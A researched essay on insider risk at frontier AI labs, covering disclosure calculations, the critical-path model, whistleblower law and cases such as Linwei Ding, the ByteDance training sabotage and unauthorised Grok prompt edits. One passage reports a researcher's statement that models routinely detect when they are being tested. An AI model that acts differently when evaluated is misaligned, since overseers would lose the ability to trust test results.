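| *g* | Cut in extinction risk if he is right about the facts | 1 in a million |
| *q* | Probability that he is right about the facts | 0.5 |
| *s* | Probability that others would have achieved the same result anyway | 0.7 |
| *h* | Added risk because the disclosure does harm, for example by helping a reckless rival | 0.1 in a million |
| *t* | Added risk from lost trust, for example because the lab stops sharing test results with its safety staff | 0.1 in a million |

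The benefit shrinks from 1 in a million to 0.15 in a million, while the added risks come to 0.2 in a million. Disclosure now leads to a net loss of 400 expected lives. With *q* at 0.9 and *s* at 0.1, it would save 4,880 expected lives. A careful calculation can therefore come out for or against disclosure, depending on differences of a fraction of one in a million, which nobody can estimate reliably. Moral conviction makes the problem worse, because someone who experiences a belief as objectively true will tend to set *q* close to 1.

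The risk of a mistaken disclosure also grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose that disclosing the document would be a mistake, that 20 employees have a copy, and that each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to disclose it. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the decision falls to whoever most favours acting. An employee who notices that 19 equally well-informed colleagues have kept quiet should treat their silence as some evidence against his own view, unless he thinks they are afraid.

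Some effective altruists also count the people who might live in future centuries, which makes N far larger than 8 billion. A larger N multiplies the added risks of a disclosure as well as the benefit, so it can't turn a harmful disclosure into a helpful one. But it makes any downside outside the brackets, such as a broken promise or a prison sentence, look even smaller by comparison. An employee who reasons this way and gets the estimates wrong has little reason left not to make a harmful disclosure.

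### The critical-path model

Security professionals usually explain insiders without giving belief such a central role. Their best-known model comes from two psychologists, Shaw and Sellers (2015), in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, an article in the CIA's journal. They describe risk building up through four elements, in roughly this order:

- **Personal predispositions**, such as a psychiatric disorder, a difficult personality, a history of breaking rules or contact with groups that oppose the organisation.
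- **Stressors**, such as a bereavement, debt or a bad performance review.
- **Concerning behaviour**, such as security violations or quarrels with colleagues.
- **Poor organisational responses**, which may mean ignoring the person or humiliating them.

Shaw and Sellers stress that very few employees show all four elements, and that a good response from the organisation can take someone off the path.

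One of their examples is Chelsea Manning, the US Army analyst who gave WikiLeaks a huge number of classified documents in 2010. They list a troubled childhood, links with hackers, problems in military service, a reprimand for posting a video of a secure facility, and a violent reaction to criticism. The Army ignored a supervisor's recommendation to discharge Manning, and later took away her weapon but not her access to secrets. The list leaves out her views on the wars she was documenting. The model accounts for belief mainly through contacts and divided loyalties, so it does little to distinguish an ideological insider from an aggrieved one.

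The model shows how conviction could combine with ordinary trouble at work. A committed employee may suffer more stress than a colleague who is there for the salary. Jones and Griep (2018), writing about burnout, call meaningful work a "double-edged sword" because people make personal sacrifices to protect its aims. For example, a safety researcher might work weekends for a year and then watch managers drop a test she considers essential. If she objects and loses her temper in a meeting, she might get a warning but no answer to her objection. She would then have both a moral and a personal complaint, and she might not be able to tell which is motivating her.

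The employer's response can make matters much worse. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of sabotage against critical information systems in which dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of the incidents. They also describe a chief information officer who lost his job for spying on executives' messages and attacked the company's systems years later. He said his motive was the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him.

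The main weakness of the model is that its evidence comes from known offenders. In one study Shaw and Sellers cite, 92% of the insiders had at least one bad experience at work before giving controlled information to a foreign government. That sounds like a strong warning sign, but it means little without the figure for employees who never spied. Suppose that 60% of all employees have such an experience over a similar period, and that one employee in 10,000 becomes an insider. Among those with a bad experience, the rate would be

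0.92 × (1/10,000) ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1.5 per 10,000.

The warning sign would raise the estimated risk by about half, but more than 9,998 of every 10,000 people it flagged would be innocent. If 92% of ordinary employees had bad experiences too, the sign would be useless.

The same problem applies to belief. Finding that several leakers were effective altruists would not establish part B without also knowing how many effective altruists had similar access and did not leak.

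Studying offenders also leaves out anyone who was never caught. A calm, well-liked employee who copies files once, for a reason they have thought through, may show none of the signs in the model. Shaw and Sellers assert that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts", but studies of offenders alone cannot establish that, because investigators who search a person's past after an arrest will usually find some trouble in it. They also concede that the ability to predict who will become an insider is "not well established". A later summary, CREST's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, still describes the characteristics that "past insiders" brought to their organisations.

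### Outside support and access

An outside community can make a breach easier by telling an unhappy employee that her judgement is right and that she will have friends, and perhaps a job, afterwards. Shaw and Sellers count contact with opposing groups before employment as a risk even when the person's profession explains it. Applied literally to AI safety, that rule would flag a large share of the field, because many researchers have worked with the same few nonprofits. Being flagged would therefore be weak evidence about any one researcher.

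Colleagues may matter more than outsiders because they are more likely to know what an insider is planning. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of insider attacks in banking and finance in which other people had specific information about the insider's plans or activities in 31% of cases. In those cases, coworkers knew 64% of the time, compared with 21% for friends and 14% for family. In a belief-heavy culture, a colleague who shares the insider's cause might keep the plan secret. But she might also be best placed to talk the insider out of it, because the insider can't dismiss her as someone who doesn't care about the cause.

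Martin and Mercer consider insiders most dangerous when a capable outside power, such as a hostile state, recruits and directs them. A movement of worried researchers has far fewer resources and much less experience of espionage than a state, so an insider who acts on conviction alone will probably be less capable than a spy.

Access then limits what the insider can do. A recruiter and a researcher may hold the same belief equally strongly, but only the researcher can probably reach a training run. Job titles are an imperfect guide to access because, as Martin and Mercer point out, insiders typically acquire more of it than their role gives them.

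### What each belief group might do

Someone who commits a breach for a cause will probably choose an act that serves it, so the motives and the likely harm differ among the four belief groups. The predictions below are based on the content of the beliefs, not on observed cases, and apply only to the small minority in each group who might break the rules.

| Group | Likely complaint | Act the belief would favour | Likely harm |
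|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists | The lab is making a catastrophe more likely | Disclosing evidence of danger, if the expected benefits seem to exceed the costs | Usually limited, but depends on the calculation |
| Safety pessimists | The lab is taking reckless risks | Disclosing test results or internal warnings; in an extreme case, sabotage to slow development | Limited for most disclosures, potentially severe for sabotage |
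| Accelerationists | The lab is holding back progress | Passing on methods, or weakening safeguards that delay a release | Lasting, because nobody can take back a known method |
| Open-source advocates | The lab is hoarding a technology that belongs to everyone | Releasing weights | Potentially very severe, because nobody can recall the copies |

Effective altruists are the hardest group to predict, because effective altruism is mainly a way of choosing between actions. The same reasoning could lead one person to disclose a document and another to stay quietly in a job where she thinks she can do more good.

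The prediction is clearer for safety pessimists, who have strong reasons not to steal weights for public release because they think wider access to a dangerous model would make catastrophe more likely. A leaked memo about a failed safety test could embarrass the company and move its share price, but it wouldn't give anyone a new capability unless it contained technical secrets. Sabotage is a more serious possibility. Someone who believes the next model could kill everyone may see damaging a training run as self-defence. Sabotage could backfire, because secretly altering a model or its safety tests might make the model more dangerous.

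Accelerationists have little to complain about at a lab that releases models quickly, so the risk they pose should rise when a lab pauses training or delays a release. The harm from an open-source advocate's breach depends mostly on the model. Leaking the weights of an old or weak model might do the company little harm, while leaking one that can carry out serious cyberattacks would give that ability to anyone with enough computing power to run it.

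These differences make a single breach rate for "believers" misleading. Security planners most fear the theft of weights, which fits the beliefs of open-source advocates much better than those of effective altruists or safety pessimists. Yet public worry about ideological insiders centres on the last two groups. Ten leaks from worried safety researchers could do a lab less harm than one engineer publishing its best model.

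## What restrains committed staff

An employee who believes in a lab's cause can lose more than her job through a breach. Colleagues who share the cause may stop trusting her, and she loses any say in how the lab does the work. She can also object or resign without breaking a rule. These restraints are the main argument against part B, and research on ordinary workplaces gives some idea of how strong they are.

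### Shared values and misconduct

Psychologists call the match between an employee's values and the employer's "person-organisation fit". *Consequences of Individuals' Fit at Work* (Kristof-Brown, Zimmerman and Johnson, 2005) pooled 172 studies of this and other kinds of fit. Fit with the organisation correlated at 0.51 with commitment and −0.35 with the intention to quit (0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 a perfect one). The correlation with actually leaving was only −0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in who left. A second meta-analysis, *The Use of Person-Organization Fit in Employment Decision Making* (Arthur, Bell and colleagues, 2006), found a correlation with leaving of 0.24 in size. People who share their employer's values therefore stay somewhat longer, but other factors have more influence on whether they leave.

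For misconduct the evidence is less direct. Dalal (2005) pooled studies of counterproductive behaviour at work and found a correlation of −0.36 with commitment to the organisation. If fit affected misconduct only by way of commitment, the implied correlation between the two would be

0.51 × (−0.36) ≈ −0.18.

This estimate is rough, because the two figures come from different samples and mostly cover everyday misconduct such as lateness, rudeness and petty theft. Still, staff who share their employer's values seem to behave slightly better than those who don't, which is the opposite of what part B predicts. A lab could lose that advantage quickly if its staff came to think it had abandoned its cause.

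Bunderson and Thompson's *The Call of the Wild* (2009) examined a more intense kind of commitment by surveying 982 zookeepers at 157 North American zoos. Zookeeping is dirty and badly paid, yet many keepers described it as a calling. Those with a stronger sense of calling were more willing to give up pay, free time and comfort, and they saw looking after the animals as a moral duty. They also held their zoo to a higher standard and were more watchful for failings. Such a keeper is easy to exploit and unlikely to quit. Her duty is to the animals rather than the zoo, but harming the zoo would usually harm the animals too. A lab researcher who feels a duty to the public might not believe that harming the lab would harm the public.

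### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two open alternatives to a breach. When an organisation gets worse, its members can leave or complain. Leaving takes less effort, but managers learn little from it about what went wrong. They learn more from complaints, which are most effective when the person could credibly leave. Loyal members put off leaving and complain for longer. Hirschman also warned that when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality may go first, and the organisation then loses its best critics.

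Hirschman added that nobody can fully leave an organisation whose product affects everyone. Parents who move a child to a private school still live in a society shaped by the public schools. Likewise, an AI researcher who quits a lab out of fear of its models will still be affected by them after their release. He thought exit for such people meant resigning in protest and continuing to fight from outside.

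Several lab employees resigned publicly in 2026. In February, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, writing of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", and Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation from OpenAI in a newspaper essay against advertising in ChatGPT (Tech Brew, 2026). The two best-known departures came in the autumn.

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on the early stages of model training at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September. The Stanford Review treated his resignation as part of a campaign. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* quotes his charge that neither company was acting responsibly. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. He also said that models routinely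 detect when someone is testing them, which the labs' own safety reports had already described. His statements therefore contained a forecast and a moral judgement but revealed no new secret. Neither Mint nor Mills reports any allegation of a breach.

Staff who can voice concerns under their own names have little need to leak them, and Coxon's former colleagues could agree with him and keep their jobs. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

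David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later, after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and overseen the safety reports on 12 major launches. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* describes his later Atlantic essay, which blamed a culture of "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. In passages that thezvi reproduced, Robinson wrote that as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. This detail draws on inside knowledge and is embarrassing, but it would not help a rival build anything. OpenAI responded by pointing to outside evaluators, closer monitoring and its willingness to pause training. As with Coxon, neither account contains an allegation of a breach.

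Robinson's example also weakens the case for treating resignations as evidence of ideology. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said Robinson "didn't approach the work from an ideological lens" and was not, to Achiam's knowledge, an effective altruist. Achiam thought the core of the criticism was right. Someone who joins a lab with no view about extinction can still come to believe it is careless by writing its safety reports.

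### An ignored warning

Raising concerns had less effect in a case the New York Times reported on 29 September 2026. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, which carries the Times report, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face incident to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time, and the two employees said no further precautions followed.

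OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. The Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, had seen messages between the employees and executives, and it noted that the workers were not authorised to speak publicly on sensitive matters. The report contains no accusation of a breach, but someone evidently let a journalist see internal messages, which was an unauthorised disclosure unless OpenAI had approved it. That is much closer to a breach than anything Coxon or Robinson is known to have done.

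According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, five people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI staff had complained about weak security since before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and had taken their concerns to senior leaders and the board. Most of the company's code sat in one shared repository, so anyone with access to it could see technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI said that much of its most sensitive work was held separately and that the repository didn't contain all its code or its model weights. In August 2026 an executive reportedly moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security, but this followed the Hugging Face incident, so it is hard to attribute the change to the earlier complaints.

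### Legal channels

An employee who gets nowhere internally may want to tell an official, but American law protects her unevenly if she does. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), which calls for Congress to go further than its present proposals, explains that there is no single federal whistleblower law. Protections for private-sector workers mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most states, though not New York, protect only reports that someone has broken the law, which excludes much of what worries lab staff because it is legal.

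| Channel | Who can use it | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers, and violations of the act itself | In force since January 2026 |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former staff of AI companies | Security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, and failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Still pending in November 2026 |
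| Company policies | Whoever the company includes | Whatever the company includes | In force, but the company can change them |

Sayidali and colleagues point out that SB 53 counts a danger as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The staff who warned OpenAI about poor monitoring might have struggled to show in advance that the danger met this high threshold. They would have had a better case if the company had failed to follow its own published safety framework, because that violates the act. The act also requires the largest developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally. It does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper, and its definition of a covered employee excludes an engineer or recruiter who discovers a problem outside her job. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*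 (Winshell, 2025), late amendments added some of these limits.

The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would lower the threshold for protection to a "substantial and specific" danger. Federal employees have been protected on those terms for decades. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical language in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and in late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent. The original was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It offers no financial reward for reporting. Legal 500 lists independent contractors among those it would cover, but Sayidali and colleagues describe contractors as an addition in the defence-bill version.

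The bill's prospects are unclear. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers are promising more oversight of AI companies. But bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless this one passes by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Company policies can cover more than the law does, since an employer can promise to hear any concern. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in 2024, and Anthropic's safety policy of that year promised staff a way to report breaches of it anonymously. But the complaint usually goes to the people responsible for the problem, or to their colleagues. A policy also can't establish why an objector later lost her job. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company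 said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, and that remaining staff will decide for themselves whether it was retaliation.

Researchers in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, are somewhat better off. British law protects workers who report a likely danger to health or safety, even when nobody has broken a law, and in limited circumstances it also covers disclosures to the press.

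### Money, prosecution and shared norms

Lab employees often hold shares worth far more than their salaries, and if they are dismissed they can lose any that have not yet vested (become theirs to keep). The risk of losing shares seems to be a strong deterrent to a breach, but it can deter open dissent even more. Coxon told Mills that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still had shares in OpenAI. If he had stayed and leaked anonymously, he would have kept his Anthropic shares unless someone caught him.

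From at least 2019 OpenAI made this problem worse by asking departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Such a rule protects a company's reputation by penalising people who leave and speak openly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign in 2024, although he believed he would lose vested shares worth nearly $2 million. The company backed down after press coverage.

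Prosecution mainly deters theft. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing AI secrets on behalf of China, and in October the Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The main federal trade-secret offence carries up to ten years in prison, but it requires intent to give someone other than the owner an economic benefit. Publishing model weights would probably meet that test, because anyone could use them. An employee who showed a reporter an email about skipped precautions would probably not meet it, and would risk dismissal and a lawsuit rather than prison.

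Many people who worry about AI safety also have their own reasons to oppose theft. The complaints in the NDTV report came from staff who thought OpenAI's secrets were too easy to steal. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and later shared it with some board members. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 over an alleged leak, so an employer may not trust even someone who wants better security to handle information properly. But years of lobbying for tighter controls are hard to reconcile with a general willingness to steal.

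Fear of speeding up rivals also restrains safety pessimists, though not open-source advocates or accelerationists. That fear is a strong reason not to leak weights or methods, but no reason to withhold a memo that would only embarrass the company.

### Encouragement from outside

Some people outside the labs think staff are too restrained. In a podcast episode, Rob Wiblin of the career advice service 80,000 Hours called for employees to object "loudly and clearly", and sometimes to quit and speak in public. He argues that this works because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and because managers fear that talented staff will decide they work for the bad guys. The second reason is Hirschman's threat of exit, applied to a firm that depends on scarce researchers.

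Wiblin's example was a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating privately. Under the draft, the federal government could halt a model's training only if the commerce secretary persuaded a court in Washington that there was an imminent danger. After critics attacked the leaked text, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part limiting states' powers. Wiblin thought the promised changes fell short and urged Anthropic's employees to keep up the pressure.

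All of this advice is about speaking up, and an employee who follows it commits no breach. Leaks are a harder case. Wiblin also wants investigative journalists to dig up information that the public has a right to know, and journalists usually need someone inside to talk to them. The draft law reached its critics through a leak, although the company was showing it around Washington, so many people outside the company could have leaked it. An unhappy employee could still reasonably conclude from the episode that leaks get results.

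She could also conclude that leaking is unnecessary. Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views by the time he spoke to Axios, and Robinson got a magazine essay and a long podcast interview. Thezvi thanked Robinson for sounding the alarm and hoped to write Robinson's name many more times. A movement that rewards people for dissenting under their own names gives them less reason to do it secretly. Nobody has measured which of these lessons staff take from the movement's encouragement, so it is unclear whether that encouragement raises or lowers the number of breaches.

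### Misconduct for the lab's sake

Strong commitment can also lead people to protect their employer when they shouldn't. Researchers call this unethical pro-organisational behaviour. Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010), in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, asked employees whether they would, for example, exaggerate a product's quality or hide bad news from customers if it helped their organisation. People who identified strongly with the organisation were more willing, but only if they also believed strongly in returning favours. The surveys measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do.

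Competition seems to make loyalty more dangerous. Across the nine studies in *Blind Loyalty?* (Hildreth, Gino and Bazerman, 2016), people who felt loyal to a group generally cheated less than others, but they cheated more when competition was intense.

Frontier labs compete intensely, and staff who think their own lab is the responsible one have a ready excuse for helping it win. Coxon described what sometimes felt to him like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. Thezvi rates Anthropic's safety culture above its rivals', but reported meeting employees who expected to muddle through because they were better at running things than "those other idiots". Someone with that attitude might understate a worrying test result or say nothing when a colleague skips a check.

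These acts could do more damage than a leaked memo, and security teams are poorly placed to catch them because no files leave the company and a manager may have approved the decision, in which case it isn't a breach. But there is little direct evidence from the labs. Coxon said he hadn't seen safety compromised at Anthropic for competitive reasons, and the executives who brushed off the two OpenAI employees were defending a release date, which doesn't require special devotion to a mission.

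### When objectors go to the press

It is plausible that people leak because nobody listened to them. In *Inside the Mind of a Whistleblower* (2012), the Ethics Resource Center, an American nonprofit, looked at employees who had reported misconduct at work. Only 18% of them ever told anyone outside the company, and 84% of those had tried an internal channel first. This doesn't prove that being ignored led them to go outside, since nearly everyone starts inside. "Outside" also included regulators, so many of these people were whistleblowers rather than leakers.

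Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, compared American companies by how much their staff used internal reporting systems. Companies with more reports went on to face fewer lawsuits and pay smaller settlements. Heavy use of a hotline may mean that staff trust it rather than that the company has more misconduct. However, these results concern lawsuits rather than leaks, and well-run companies may have both better hotlines and fewer legal problems.

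The events at OpenAI partly fit the worry. Kokotajlo's dispute became public after the company tried to buy his silence, and the two employees' emails reached the Times after executives had dismissed them. In both cases the company had first closed off a lawful route. But both cases became news, and newspapers would not report on an objector who was ignored and then did nothing. The Reuters account helps correct for this because it covers a long period in which many people complained and felt ignored. They knew where the company was vulnerable. Reuters's sources described the weaknesses, but the report attributes no theft or sabotage to the people who had complained about them.

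An employee is probably most likely to move from objecting to leaking when she expects harm soon and thinks resigning would come too late to prevent it. Having no official she can safely tell would add to the pressure. Seeing colleagues punished might too, although OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October could equally frighten others into silence. SB 53 offers a chance to test whether lacking a protected channel causes leaks, because in January 2026 it gave one to some staff at the largest developers but not to their colleagues in other jobs. If it does, leaks by the protected staff should fall relative to leaks by their colleagues, but investigators could measure this only if they can identify the leakers.

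## Insider cases at AI developers, by motive

Most of the insiders AI developers have identified became known because a company sued them, dismissed them or called the FBI. An engineer who takes files to a competitor leaves evidence and gives the employer a reason to sue, while someone who shows a memo to a reporter may never be identified. The twelve cases compared here are only some of the better-known ones from 2022 to December 2026, so any count of motives is partial.

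Confidence in the motive given for each person is high only if a court's findings or documents from the time support it, and low if the evidence is mostly one side's account.

### Theft for money or a career

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the systems its data centres use to train large AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023. The trade secrets in them covered Google's custom AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, but not the weights of any model.

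The evidence for a commercial motive is strong. By about June 2022 Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and by early 2023 he was founding his own company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a line about Google's platform from a company document he circulated: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

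Some evidence also points to national loyalty. In late 2023 Ding applied to a Chinese government talent-recruitment programme and wrote that he planned to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. But applicants to such a programme have an obvious reason to write that, and he applied months after taking the files.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026), ruling that prosecutors had too little evidence of what Ding knew or intended while he was taking the files. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's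 description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

The theft convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The judge said the standard range of zero to six months did not reflect how serious the theft was. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). Accounts that still call him a convicted spy are out of date. Patriotic feeling remains possible after the ruling, but the job talks and investor pitches are enough to explain the theft.

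Xuechen Li's case is similar but unproven. He was an engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and worked on its chatbot, Grok. In August 2025 xAI sued him, alleging that he took confidential files about Grok after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of xAI shares. A federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. If he did take the files, the new job suggests a career motive, but his purpose is less clear because he already had the job and the money.

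The following month xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that it had obtained secrets through several recruits, including another engineer and a finance executive. OpenAI denied this. One company's lawsuits can therefore add several alleged thefts to the count, and a company is more likely to sue when a competitor stands to gain.

Other cases are hard to classify because the large developers do much besides AI. The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* announced charges against three engineers over secrets from Google and other firms. The data allegedly went to places including Iran. The case is not among the twelve because Google also makes phones and runs a search engine, and a theft from those businesses would reveal little about the beliefs of its AI staff.

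### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, accused an intern of deliberately disrupting the training of a research model in 2024. It dismissed the intern that August and later sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The company said that its commercial products and main language models were unaffected. It also said that online claims of damage to thousands of chips and losses of tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated.

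Chinese media reported that the intern was unhappy with how the team allocated computing resources. That would make the motive a grievance, but the reports are weak evidence of it. This is the only one of the twelve cases that involves alleged sabotage of a training run, which is what people fear an extreme safety pessimist would do. If ByteDance's account is right, an intern with an ordinary complaint had enough access to do it.

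### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at Meta, joined OpenAI in July 2025. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October 2026 and accused him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*, prosecutors say he had no authority to enter the room. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

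The engineer is charged with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and doesn't require prosecutors to prove that he spied for anyone. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* notes that the authorities had not publicly established that a foreign government was involved. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026).

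Later hearings gave more detail about the alleged recordings but less about their purpose. Prosecutors said in November that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, including dozens from meetings at OpenAI, and trade-secret material on his computer. A week earlier, they had said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. These statements are compatible, because an engineer can have confidential material on a computer without having stolen it. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that the government also said he had sorted transcripts of some recordings by date and content. If so, he probably had some use for them in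 mind.

On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The next day prosecutors asked the court to reverse the decision, arguing that his contacts with Saudi officials gave him a reason to leave the country. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported that a hearing on their request was set for 3 December. The Saudi government had also offered to help pay his bail, though governments often help citizens who are in jail abroad. These facts bear on whether he might flee, but they don't explain why he would have recorded the meetings.

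The best evidence on motive is a set of messages reported in Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal* (2026). A member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI venture and told him in May 2026 that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors read as full agreement. Asked when he would leave OpenAI, he said he would stay until his stock vested. His motive could have been patriotism, career or money, and none of the reported messages concern the recordings. According to NDTV, prosecutors also say he searched for which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. This suggests he was interested in the company's Saudi business, but does not establish what he meant to do with anything he learned.

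If a trial established loyalty to Saudi Arabia as Alfozan's motive, it would probably count as ideology under the MICE scheme. But it would not support the claim about belief-heavy labs, because he was a Saudi citizen long before he joined OpenAI and people in every industry feel loyal to their countries.

### The changes to Grok

In 2025 xAI twice reported that an employee had changed Grok's system prompt without permission. A system prompt is the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot, usually hidden from users. Changing it doesn't affect the model's weights but can alter what millions of people read.

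In February, users found that the prompt told Grok to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led its engineering, said that an employee who thought the change would help had made it without asking anyone. xAI reversed the change. Babuschkin also said that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture.

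If Babuschkin was right, the employee was trying to protect the company or its owner, which makes this a case of misplaced loyalty. Babuschkin also blamed the employee for absorbing too little of the company's culture, which is the opposite of the claim about belief-heavy cultures. But he had an interest in blaming a newcomer rather than the company's leaders, and the employee has not given a public account under their own name.

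The second change was more overtly political. On 14 May 2025 Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of its policies and values. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a team to monitor the chatbot around the clock. It did not name the person or give a motive.

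This is the most plausible case of ideological tampering among the twelve, because few people would choose that subject without caring about it. But the employee may instead have wanted to please Musk, who had often spoken publicly about violence against white South Africans, or to embarrass him by making the chatbot look absurd. The company's claim that the change was unauthorised is also open to doubt, because it had good reason to blame an individual.

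Even if the employee acted on a sincere political belief, it was not one of the beliefs that make people worry about AI labs. The belief also seems close to the owner's own, so the case is a poor example of an employee in conflict with an employer. Twice in three months, one person was able to change the prompt without approval, which is better evidence of weak controls than of an unusually ideological staff.

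### Aschenbrenner and Izmailov

OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Izmailov had also worked on that team before moving to reasoning research.

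Aschenbrenner replied in a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He said he had checked it for sensitive material and shared it with three outside researchers for comments, which he described as normal practice at OpenAI at the time. When he asked what had been confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought that timetable was already public because OpenAI had announced a four-year plan for the superalignment team.

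Aschenbrenner believed that OpenAI also dismissed him over his memo about Chinese espionage. He had shared it with some board members after an outsider broke into the company's systems in 2023 and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI told Reuters that the intruder reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. Aschenbrenner told Patel that HR gave him a formal warning for sharing the memo, and that OpenAI cited the memo as a major reason when it dismissed him. A company spokesperson told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

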